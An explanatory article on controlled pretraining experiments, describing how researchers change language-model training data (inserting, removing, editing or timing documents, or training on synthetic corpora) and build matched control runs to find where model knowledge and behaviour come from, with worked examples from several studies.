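# Controlled pretraining experiments: how changing the training data shows where language model behaviour comes from

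## What is a controlled pretraining experiment?

In a controlled pretraining experiment, researchers train a language model with one deliberate change, usually to its training data, and compare it with a model trained the same way without the change. If the two models differ by more than chance would produce, the change caused the difference. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) also applies the term to changes of architecture or learning objective, but questions about where a model's knowledge, skills and habits come from are mostly questions about data.

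### How a language model learns

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. It generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Predicting the next token well requires more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that a model could learn some mathematics from a sentence about the square root of 4, and that a model trained on text that often refers to professors as "he" might come to associate the profession with men.

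A model's predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. A small research model has tens of millions of parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more. At each training step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model and measures the loss. For a single token, the loss in nats is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for a probability of one. The computer averages the loss over the batch and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of research models for 143,000 steps with about 2.1 million tokens per batch, or roughly 300 billion tokens in all.

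Developers now run this process in stages, with different data at each. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources. Midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens selected to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and a shorter stage on long documents completes the base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The model imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. Midtraining and post-training overlap somewhat, because the midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and written-out reasoning. A behaviour seen in the finished assistant could have started at any of these stages.

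### Why correlation is not enough

A finished language model may answer some factual questions well and others badly, perhaps because its training corpus mentions some facts more often than others. Accuracy does correlate with how often the corpus mentions a fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. Newer models show a similar pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Across 16 of those models, parameter count and the number of published works on a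 topic together accounted for 60% of the variance in the references' accuracy.

Facts that come up often also differ from rare ones in other ways. They may be easier to ask about, and they appear in more varied wordings and beside other facts from which a model could infer them. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises both with how often an entity appears and with how often the particular name used in the question appears, two counts that probably rise together. Frequency also leaves much unexplained. According to *LMEnt* (2025), models forget some facts that appear more than a thousand times in training and learn some that appear fewer than ten times, perhaps because learning also depends on when in training a fact appears or how the text names the things involved. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training corpora, so they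 used publication counts instead. They write that a direct test of cause would need controlled pretraining that varies a topic's frequency independently of model size.

Kandpal and colleagues had already tested in two ways whether the correlation was causal. They first checked whether questions about rare facts are harder. Human annotators, who could read the relevant background text, did best on those questions, so difficulty for people does not explain the pattern, though difficulty for models still might. They therefore trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, and another on the same corpus after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped a great deal on the questions that had had many relevant documents. It hardly dropped on those that had had few, because neither model could answer them.

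This is much better evidence than the correlation, though the comparison was not perfectly controlled. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues therefore looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted. A generally weaker model would do worse on those questions too, but a slight general decline is unlikely to explain a large drop concentrated on the facts that had been common.

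### The treatment effect

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define what such an experiment tries to measure, using a framework from causal inference. The training recipe is everything that fixes how a model is trained: architecture, data, data order, learning rate and so on. Call the change *a* and the measured outcome *y*, for instance a test score. The treatment effect is then

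E[*y*(*a*) | recipe] − E[*y*(no change) | recipe]

where E stands for the average over random variation between runs. In words, it is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, for one given recipe. The run without the change is the control run.

In an invented example, a team wants to know whether adding chemistry texts to the training data improves a model's score on a chemistry test. It trains three models with the added texts, which score 62, 60 and 64, and three without them, which score 55, 57 and 53. The averages are 62 and 55, so the estimated effect is 7 points.

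Without repeated runs, a team that trained one model of each kind could have found a difference as small as 3 points (60 against 57) or as large as 11 (64 against 53). Some of this variation comes from the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial parameters. König and colleagues count seeds as part of the recipe, so strictly their average covers only variation that nobody controls, whereas a team that changes the seed between runs also averages over seeds. Some variation would remain even with a fixed seed. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated the same stretch of training from the same starting point, on the same data in the same order, and still got different results, which they attributed to how training spreads work across many processors.

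The words "for one given recipe" matter because a causal effect could easily depend on model size and training length. Biderman and colleagues found that a correlation did. How often terms appeared in the training data was largely uncorrelated with performance on related tasks in their smaller models, and the correlation emerged in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more only after about 65,000 steps. König and colleagues distinguish four kinds of validity, one of which is whether an effect found with one recipe carries over to another.

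The change to the training data can also be a matter of degree. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the share of each source in the corpus, such as books, code or forums, as a treatment that can take any value. In principle, a researcher could train a model at every share and plot how the result changes, but retraining for every candidate mixture is often impractical. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 once through all its stages took about 56 days.

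### Three families of experiment

Bordt and Pawelczyk sort existing work by how much of the training the experimenter changes. Their strict definition covers only models trained from scratch, but they also discuss experiments that start from a partly trained model.

**Targeted interventions** change a small part of an otherwise ordinary pretraining run by inserting, removing, editing or moving some documents. A clear early example is *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* by Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021). They tested whether BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, chose "adds" or "add" to match the subject of a sentence. BERT made fewer errors when the correct form was common, and when it was more common than the verb's other form. Because these two conditions tend to occur together, the correlation could not show which one mattered. The researchers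 therefore removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the corpus and put back a fixed number, balancing singular and plural forms. They trained a new BERT for each of nine numbers between 1 and 10,000, and errors fell steadily as the number rose. In further runs, they held the count of one form constant and raised the count of the other, and errors on the constant form increased. Both a form's own frequency and its frequency relative to the other form therefore affect errors. The changes touched less than 1% of the training data. This kind of experiment lets researchers control the chosen documents inside a realistic corpus, but they don't fully know what the model learns from the rest of it.

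**Wholly synthetic training** uses only generated data whose rules the experimenter knows completely. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) generated strings of letters with probabilistic automata, simple machines that move between states with known probabilities and emit a letter at each move. One of their automata produces either strings made only of the letter *a* or strings that begin with *b* and contain an odd number of *b*s. A single setting controls how often each kind appears, but changing it also changes the typical length of the strings. If a model does badly on the odd-*b* strings, the cause may be too few examples, the change in length, or a pattern that is hard for that kind of network to learn.

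They then estimated in two ways how performance depends on the number of examples. For the correlational estimate, they drew many random settings, trained a model on the text from each, and plotted performance against the number of examples that happened to occur. For the causal estimate, they forced an exact number of examples into the text regardless of the settings. The two estimates differed in all three groups of experiments. In a group with many different automata, the correlational trend even reversed, because automata that rarely produce a given pattern tend to be unusual in other ways, so selecting corpora with few examples also selects those automata. Nobody could have run this check so exactly with natural text. The experimenter controls every rule behind the data, but the data doesn't resemble the text that real models learn from.

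Some work falls between these two families. *LECAT* (2026) trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on synthetic stories, out of concern that the very mixed documents behind existing open models had confounded its findings. The researchers inserted statements into the stories about invented categories, such as "valins", whom the text associates with being poor. They fully control the inserted knowledge, but no short list of rules describes the stories around it.

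**Continual-pretraining probes** start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and continue its training on changed data. Nadkarni and colleagues did this with OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They picked facts that the model had first learned during a particular short stretch of training, went back to the checkpoint before it, and replaced the documents in which the two halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", occur together. After they repeated the stretch, the model got fewer of the facts right. It still beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer by 31 to 67 percentage points, depending on the model and the stretch. Shared mentions in the latest data therefore help a model learn a fact but do not account for all of the learning. Earlier training may account for the rest. This design takes a fraction of the compute of a full run, but it cannot rule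 out that explanation because the experimenter controls only the training after the checkpoint.

### Where the method came from

The method comes partly from linguistics, where researchers ask what a learner could work out from the sentences it encounters. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version called filtered corpus training. English speakers accept "any" in "Mary didn't eat any cookies" but reject it in "Mary ate any cookies". The researchers wanted to know whether models learn a general notion of the contexts that allow words like "any", or only notice where those words appear. They removed every sentence containing such a word from a Wikipedia corpus of about 90 million tokens and trained new models on the rest. These models learned to distinguish contexts that allow the words from contexts that don't, even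 without seeing the words themselves. A simple classifier reading the models' internal states could tell the contexts apart 95% of the time, compared with 97% for models trained on the full corpus.

Wei and colleagues' verb experiments appeared in the same year, and linguists have continued to use the approach. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, removed, altered and added sentences to find out how models learn that some English verbs cannot normally be used in the passive. For *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026), researchers trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI design, from scratch on altered versions of a corpus, with three seeds for each. The alterations made the text more or less predictable, so comparing the models' loss would have mixed up how hard the text was to predict with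 how well the models had learned. The researchers instead compared the models' grammatical judgements on test sentences altered in the same way.

In 2023 Biderman and colleagues applied the idea to larger, general-purpose models. Their Pythia suite has 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with public training data in a known order and 154 checkpoints per model, so part of the training can be rerun with a change. For models of four sizes, they went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end and repeated the last 7% of training on the same data in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model they also repeated the last 21%. These reruns were continual-pretraining probes, in the terms used above.

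The change reduced stereotyped answers at every model size on WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations along stereotyped lines. The largest model in the experiment, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. A second test, CrowS-Pairs, also showed less bias, but its scores fluctuated so much during training that it may not be reliable. General language ability barely changed. Biderman and colleagues argued that comparing two different corpora could not have shown the effect of the pronouns, because the corpora would have differed in many other ways.

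The swap made feminine pronouns more common everywhere and also put them next to occupations where they had been rare, and either change could have moved the scores. Nadkarni and colleagues later ran a narrower version on OLMo 2. They swapped pronouns only in documents that mention an occupation for which the model showed bias, always against the stereotype, and repeated each run three times. The bias shrank in both the 1-billion- and the 7-billion-parameter model, for both male- and female-stereotyped occupations. Since the swap worked in both directions, a general rise in feminine pronouns cannot fully explain the result. However, the team did not check that each pronoun referred to the person with the occupation.

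## How do you make two training runs differ in only one thing?

Changing the training data nearly always changes more than the researcher intends. An inserted document takes the place of another, and deleting one topic also removes some text about related topics. Researchers can't avoid these side effects entirely, so they try to build a control run with the same ones. They also have to choose a hypothesis, a change to the data, how much of it to make and when in training to make it, and an outcome measure.

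### The hypothesis

"The model knows the capital of France because it read about it" is too vague to test, because it doesn't determine which documents to change. Nadkarni and colleagues made the claim testable by narrowing it to recent documents that mention both "France" and "Paris", then replacing those documents. Only a fraction of them contained enough information to work out the capital of France, so the experiment measured the effect of mentioning the two names together, which is not quite the effect of stating the fact. König and colleagues call this a matter of construct validity, meaning whether the change and the outcome in the experiment are the ones that the question is about.

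A broader change can have a stronger effect but is harder to interpret. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either name, the models no longer learned the facts at all. But this version changed 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 5% for the narrower one, and anything those documents had in common could be responsible. The experiments in *From Copying to Composition* (2026) have a similar limitation. Researchers continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on ordinary documents, on a mixture with 3% synthetic documents, or on passages that define a term and later use it. Comparing the results can show that the datasets have different effects, but not which property of the documents causes the difference.

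### Inserting and repeating text

Adding text to the training data makes training longer, which could improve the model in general, so researchers usually replace existing text and keep the number of tokens constant. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, where they reran the midtraining of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to measure how much training on a document once raises the probability that the model gives to its text. The training data came in chunks of 4,096 tokens. They wrote each inserted document over as many chunks as it needed, kept the original text in any space left in the last chunk, and left all other chunks in place. Because every inserted document began at the start of a chunk, its effect may be easier to detect than that of an ordinary document. For the Hubble models, which were built to study memorisation, researchers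 instead spliced texts into the training sequences.

Keeping the number of tokens constant doesn't solve a second problem, which is that inserted documents also teach the model about their subject and style. Banaei and colleagues dealt with this by random assignment. They grouped documents by source and length, sorted them by how hard the model found them before the experiment, and paired neighbours. A coin flip then decided which document of each pair to insert. Call a document's gain the average log-probability per token that the changed model gives it, minus the same figure for the control model. The estimated effect of reading a document is then

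average over pairs of [gain of the inserted document − gain of its held-out partner]

This precaution made a large difference. On held-out arXiv research papers, the changed model did 0.042 nats per token better than the other model although neither had read those papers, probably because the changed model had read thousands of other arXiv papers. Its advantage on the inserted papers was only 0.023 nats larger. If the researchers had compared the two models only on the inserted papers, they would have credited the whole gain of about 0.065 nats to having read those particular papers.

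A placebo insertion is another way to separate the effect of a change's content from the disturbance that any change causes. It alters the same amount of text in the same place, but the new text lacks the property under test. Bordt and Pawelczyk modified one training run in ten ways, one of which was to replace 1.5 billion tokens with other text from the same corpus. A different shuffle of the corpus could have included that text in the run, so this modification shows the effect of replacement alone.

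*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) shows why an experiment needs a placebo, although it changed prompts instead of training data. Putting a list of French–English word pairs before English test questions raised a small French model's scores by 2.33 percentage points, but an unrelated list raised them by 2.60 points. Without the unrelated list for comparison, the translations would have seemed to explain the gain.

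Repeating a text also changes when the model last saw it. If copies fall at random points in training, a text with many copies will probably have one near the end, so comparing one copy with sixteen mixes the effects of repetition and recency. Researchers can reduce this problem by varying the number of copies and their spacing separately. Banaei and colleagues spread the copies of most repeated papers across the run, but for one group they placed all four copies of each paper within 1% of the run.

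### Removing text

A filter that removes a topic also removes harmless text about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models without text related to biological threats. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They chose to remove too much because any relevant document left in would weaken the experiment. In the midtraining data, the list flagged 9.36% of documents. A classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples cleared nearly half of these, leaving 4.96% to remove. If the classifier was roughly right, much of what the list flagged was ordinary science.

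In one version of the midtraining data, the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that scientific text stayed about as common as before. They also trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data, so that every model got 550 billion tokens of training. A small side effect is that some text was repeated for the filtered models.

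Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much filtering out one topic damages a neighbouring one. They ranked the documents of an educational web corpus by medical content, removed the top 20% of tokens, and trained models of four sizes, from 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. The loss on correct answers to medical questions was 1.24 to 1.39 higher than for models trained on the unfiltered corpus. For biology questions it was 0.30 to 0.49 higher, and for general questions it differed by at most 0.10. Better filtering could probably prevent only part of the damage to biology, because medical texts also teach biology. The filtered models were also slightly better at predicting the kind of text that remained, perhaps because they had trained only on it.

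A finer filter can target individual words instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In the first, the model still reads the unwanted words but isn't trained to predict them. The text stays coherent, though the model may still learn something from those words when it predicts what follows. In the second, a special marker replaces each unwanted word, which hides the information but leaves gaps in the text.

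### Editing text

Edited text may read unnaturally, and a difference between the two models may come from that rather than from the intended change. Even swapping pronouns depends on grammar, because "his" becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his". Nadkarni and colleagues used a program that analyses sentence structure to choose the right form.

Differences in formatting can cause the same trouble. In one part of their study, Banaei and colleagues inserted papers converted from LaTeX, the source format of many scientific papers, and held out papers converted from PDF files. The control model had read neither group, but its scores still ranked a random pair of papers, one from each group, in the order expected from training 84% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers therefore could not take a difference in scores between the groups as evidence of training. When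 they scored both groups in the same format, the control model's figure fell to 47% or 48%.

Researchers can also make a placebo edit, which disturbs the text just as much but leaves out the information of interest. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) does this in post-training, where one model learns from another model's choices. The control model trains on the same prompts in the same order, for the same number of updates, but with the choices shuffled among the prompts. A stricter control keeps the frequency of each chosen word exactly the same but changes the answer to half of the prompts. If a control model changed as much as the main model, the particular choices could not explain the change.

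### Dose and timing

The dose must be large enough to have a measurable effect, but larger doses also have larger side effects. A team that doesn't know how much to use can adjust the dose during training. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested every 1,000 steps how well their model knew some invented facts, then inserted more or fewer texts about them accordingly. This works well for reaching a target but less well for measuring how the result depends on the dose, because the dose now also depends on how well the model is learning.

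Timing is also hard to isolate. Moving a document earlier in training displaces other data and gives the model more time to forget the document. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is also usually higher earlier in training. In the midtraining run that Banaei and colleagues studied, the learning rate fell steadily to zero. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had an effect of 0.084 nats per token soon after the model read them, and about 21% of that effect remained at the end of training. Documents inserted after update 20,000 had an initial effect of 0.022 nats per token, of which 82% remained. The final effect was therefore about 0.018 nats per token for both groups.

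Researchers who tested only the finished model would therefore conclude that timing made no difference and that the model forgot almost nothing. The team avoided this mistake by scoring every document at checkpoints throughout the run. The two influences might not have cancelled out with a different learning-rate schedule.

Correcting for one difference that timing causes between runs can create another. In addition to filtering, Glarou and Jaggi periodically took training steps that made medical text less probable, hoping to make medical knowledge harder to restore later. They compared models in which these steps began at the start of training, 20% of the way through, or 60% of the way through. To keep the number of these steps the same, they had to put them closer together in the late-starting runs. Medical knowledge was harder to restore after the late starts, but the closer spacing could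 have been the reason. So they also tried the close spacing from the start of training, and it did not make the knowledge as hard to restore.

### The control run

The control run should have the same initial weights, learning-rate schedule and number of training tokens as the experimental run, and the same data in the same order except for the change being tested. If the runs restart from a checkpoint, they should also start with the same optimizer state, which is the running averages that the training algorithm keeps from earlier updates.

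A published model can serve as the control, but it often has to be adapted first. Bordt and Pawelczyk gave their model the same initial weights and batches as a public OLMo 2 model, but had enough compute for only 100,000 steps, far fewer than the original. They copied the original learning rate for 90,000 steps, then lowered it to zero over the last 10,000. To make the control, they took the public checkpoint from step 90,000 and trained it for another 10,000 steps on unmodified data, lowering the learning rate in the same way. Otherwise the comparison would have been unfair, because only their own model would have had the final drop in learning rate.

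Even with all of this fixed, repeated runs differ somewhat, which can distort a comparison. Nadkarni and colleagues selected multiple-choice questions that the original model had answered correctly at a certain checkpoint. When they repeated the stretch of training before that checkpoint on unchanged data, the models answered only 78% to 90% of those questions correctly, presumably because some of the original answers were lucky. If the researchers had compared the runs on changed data with the original run, they would have mistaken this drop for an effect of the data.

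Small experiments can avoid the problem by making the computation fully deterministic. Two runs with the same seed then have identical weights until their data differ. Researchers can check this by comparing hashes of each run's last checkpoint before that point. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one bit of the file would almost certainly give a different string, so matching hashes show that the models were still the same.

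An exact match isn't always necessary. Banaei and colleagues repeated their analysis with a control model that had read the same data in a different order. The average effect was still 0.022 nats per token, and they would have needed 14 pairs of documents instead of 13 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But their experiment averaged over thousands of documents, and a study of a single document could average out much less of the noise.

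### The outcome measure

A team that tries enough measures will probably find a difference in one of them by chance. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, about one would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if there were no effect.) Researchers can guard against chance findings by recording the main measure and comparison before training (preregistration). They can also set conditions for success. In *From Copying to Composition*, a change to the data counted as a success only if the model passed fixed thresholds that it did not reach with the original documents, and its loss on two sets of validation text rose by no more than 0.02 nats.

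A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected a difference. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an experiment would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%. Researchers can use it before training to estimate how many runs they need, and afterwards to interpret a null result.

### A worked example: one passage in one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured what happens when a model reads a single passage once. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using the same eight seeds in each of four conditions. Training took 9,536 steps, each with a batch of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. At step 200, when the learning rate reached its peak, they replaced one row of the batch.

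In one condition, the new row contained a 194-token passage about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer in 1964. In another, it contained an equally long passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist who supposedly played on the Beatles' records. A third condition used random characters instead, and the fourth, the control, kept the original row. The rest of the new row was the same in the first three conditions. Each of those runs therefore differed from its control run by a whole row, but the Nicol and Harrington runs differed from each other only in the passage.

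The researchers also matched the two prose passages on how much they altered the update at step 200. They measured this as the change in the batch's gradient, the list of numbers that determines how far and in which direction each parameter moves. The two changes differed in size by 0.14%. For every seed, the hash of the weights at step 199 matched across all four conditions.

The preregistered outcome was the loss barrier, a measure of how different two finished models are. Measuring it involves gradually blending the weights of one model into those of the other and recording the loss on unseen text at 21 points along the way. The barrier is the greatest amount by which the loss rises above a straight line between the losses of the two original models. It averaged 0.148 between changed runs and their control runs, compared with 4.93 between control runs with different seeds. The Harrington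 barriers were on average 0.0068 higher than the Nicol barriers (p = 0.51). The minimum detectable effect was 0.032, about a fifth of the 0.148 average, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller difference.

Speck and Shepard later added a more direct measure, which they had not registered: how well the models predicted the passages themselves. For each passage and seed, they calculated

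loss of the model that read the other passage − loss of the model that read this passage

At step 199 the difference was exactly zero. Fifty steps after the insertion, the models trained on a passage predicted it better than the other models did, for both passages and all eight seeds. The differences of 0.039 and 0.044 nats mean that training on a passage made a typical token in it about 4% more probable. By the end of training, the researchers detected no difference for either passage. The intervals in the last row of the table are approximate and are calculated from the researchers' other figures.

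| Effect on passage loss, in nats | Harrington (invented) | Nicol (real) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps after insertion | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| End of training | 0.010 (p = 0.25) | −0.009 (p = 0.71) |
| Minimum detectable effect at the end | 0.025 | 0.079 |
| 95% interval at the end | −0.01 to 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.05 |

The null result is much more informative for the Harrington passage than for the Nicol passage. If the early effect of 0.039 nats for Harrington had lasted, the experiment would probably have detected it, so the effect most likely shrank. Some of it could still have remained, since Banaei and colleagues found an average effect of 0.022 nats per token at the end of their much larger run, and Speck and Shepard would often have missed an effect of that size. For the Nicol passage, the minimum detectable effect is larger than the early effect, so the experiment might have missed the effect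 even if the models had forgotten nothing.

As training went on, the effect on the passage faded and the noise grew. At step 249, runs with the same seed still had almost the same weights, so little else could obscure the passage's effect. The distance between the weights of a changed run and its control run then grew from about 1.4 to about 235 by the end, which is 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds. This distance was nearly the same for both prose passages and for the random characters, so it depended very little on what the passage said.

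The drift also shows why the researchers compared the two passages with each other. By the end of training, one group of changed models differed from the control models by 0.052 nats on a passage they had not been trained on, again in all eight seeds. If the researchers had compared the changed models only with the controls, this difference would have looked like an effect of training on the passage. They used the Nicol and Harrington runs as placebos for each other, which removed any difference from the control that the changed runs shared.

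The experiment could not show whether it matters that a passage is true, because the true passage was also the one whose subject appeared in the training data. It was about Nicol, whose full name appears there four times, three of them in a document about him. The false passage was about Harrington, whose full name never appears. Speck and Shepard had registered the experiment as a comparison of a true passage with a false one, but after seeing the result they described it as a comparison of a subject the corpus mentions with one it doesn't. To separate the two properties, they would have needed passages such as false claims about Nicol and true claims about someone the corpus never mentions. More seeds would not have helped, because every seed used the same two passages. The researchers write that they would now use the same computing budget for more pairs of passages instead.

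## What can be learned from models trained only on synthetic data?

When researchers write the entire training corpus, they can change one property at a time, which lets them separate properties that Speck and Shepard's two passages mixed together. They can also invent people and decide how often each one appears. Because they know every fact and rule in the corpus, they can use a program to check whatever the model writes. They can also be certain that a test question never appeared in training. With web text, a search might find exact copies of a question but would probably miss paraphrases and translations.

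### Learning from examples in the prompt

Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. When OpenAI's GPT-3 showed this ability in 2020, it was a puzzle because nobody had trained the model specifically to do it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked whether the statistics of the training data could explain it in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Natural text is "bursty", meaning that a rare word that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon. It also contains a huge number of rare words, and many words change their meaning with the context.

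The researchers built these properties into sequences of images from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. In every training sequence, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) received eight labelled drawings, then had to predict the label of a ninth. In the basic setup, each character kept the same label throughout training. In the bursty sequences, the ninth drawing's character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could answer correctly either by using the label it had learned earlier in training or by copying it from the sequence.

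Two tests showed whether a model had learned to copy labels from the examples in a sequence or to recall them from memory. The first used characters that the model had never seen and gave them new labels in every sequence, so memory could not help. The second used familiar characters that did not appear among the eight examples, so there was no label to copy. As the share of bursty sequences rose, models got better at the copying test and worse at the memory test. The same happened when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotating and flipping the drawings raised it to 12,800. In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of characters, and it became stronger when each character had several possible labels.

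Real language models can do both things, but most of these models learned one method at the expense of the other. In the experiments so far, every character was equally common. In natural languages, a few words are very common and most are rare, roughly following Zipf's law:

frequency of the item with rank *x* ∝ 1/*x*^α, with α close to 1

When Chan and colleagues set α to 1 for their characters, a single model did well on both tests, although it remembered only the common characters. At α = 0, the model learned only to copy, and at high values of α it lost the ability to copy.

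The architecture mattered as well as the data. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, never did better than chance on the copying test, even with the same data and number of parameters. The experiments also don't show how much each property of the data matters for text. The models predicted a single label per sequence, and Chan and colleagues list symbolic inputs and next-token prediction among the things still to try.

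### Memorising a text without learning its facts

A model that answers "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" may have learned the answer from a biography or from text containing that same question and answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models* (Part 3.1 of a series), separated these possibilities by inventing 100,000 people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and the employer's city. Each biography had one sentence per attribute, which a program worded using one of about 50 templates.

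The researchers trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. The training data included biographies of the people in the test but no questions about them, so a correct answer had to come from the biographies.

With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. When it reread a biography, it predicted the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes through the data. Varying the biographies made an enormous difference, with the architecture and training settings unchanged:

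| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about people in the test half |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording and orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal state at several points in a biography. For the model trained on one biography per person, the classifiers predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time, close to chance, until just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person with this birth date, who was born in this city and studied this subject at this university, works for Meta". That is enough to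 complete the biography, but not to answer a question that gives only the person's name.

When the model had been trained on five varied biographies of each person, the classifier could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them. Changing the order had made the other attributes unreliable clues, so the model had to connect each attribute with the name. This would also explain why the model trained on single biographies correctly answered 33% of questions about birth dates, far more than for most other attributes, since the birth date was the only attribute that always came straight after the name. The probing evidence is correlational, but the comparison between training sets shows that variation in the text caused the improvement in answers.

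Varied text about some people also helped the model answer questions about others. The researchers added biographies of another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia instead did not have this effect. How well a model can use a fact therefore depends partly on how the corpus presents other facts of the same kind, which cannot be measured by counting the documents that mention the fact.

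The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. The model first learned the answers from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to studying to pass the test.

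### How a model learns a fact, and when it starts to make facts up

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used a similar set of biographies to follow learning over time. By default, they trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of 64,000 invented people for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, or about 32 biographies per person. Every sentence repeated the person's name, and sentence order varied. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 in the training biographies and kept the other five for testing, so the model could not do well just by memorising sentences.

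They measured the loss on the attributes and compared it with the loss of an ideal model that has learned which values are possible but nothing about any particular person. For example, there were 100 fields of study, so the ideal model would give each a probability of one in a hundred, for a loss of 4.6 nats. A model can reach a lower loss only if it has learned something about individuals.

The model learned in three stages. Its loss fell quickly to the lowest level possible without knowing anything about particular individuals, stayed there for a long time, and then fell again as the model began to learn about them. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, which the researchers varied from 4,000 to 256,000. A team that stopped training during the plateau could wrongly conclude that the model was unable to learn the facts.

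During the plateau, the model appears to be learning how to use attention, which determines how much each position in a text draws on each earlier position in a transformer. To recall where someone studied, for example, the model has to draw on the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch but gave it the attention weights of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model's plateau disappeared. This suggests that a model can store facts efficiently only once it has learned which earlier positions to draw on.

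Making some people appear in the data more often than others shortened the plateau. When the frequency of people followed a power law like the one in Chan and colleagues' work, the plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. The model seems to learn how to look up a name from the few people who appear often, which may partly explain why celebrities helped in the earlier experiments. But it then learns about rare people slowly, because it seldom reads about them.

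Zucchet and colleagues tried to get both benefits by starting with a subset of the people and adding the rest later. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way got 94.9% of the attributes right. A model trained on only 83,000 people got 97.7% right for those people, which is equivalent to 63% of the attributes for all 128,000. They suggest that synthetic data could likewise serve as a warm-up before natural text.

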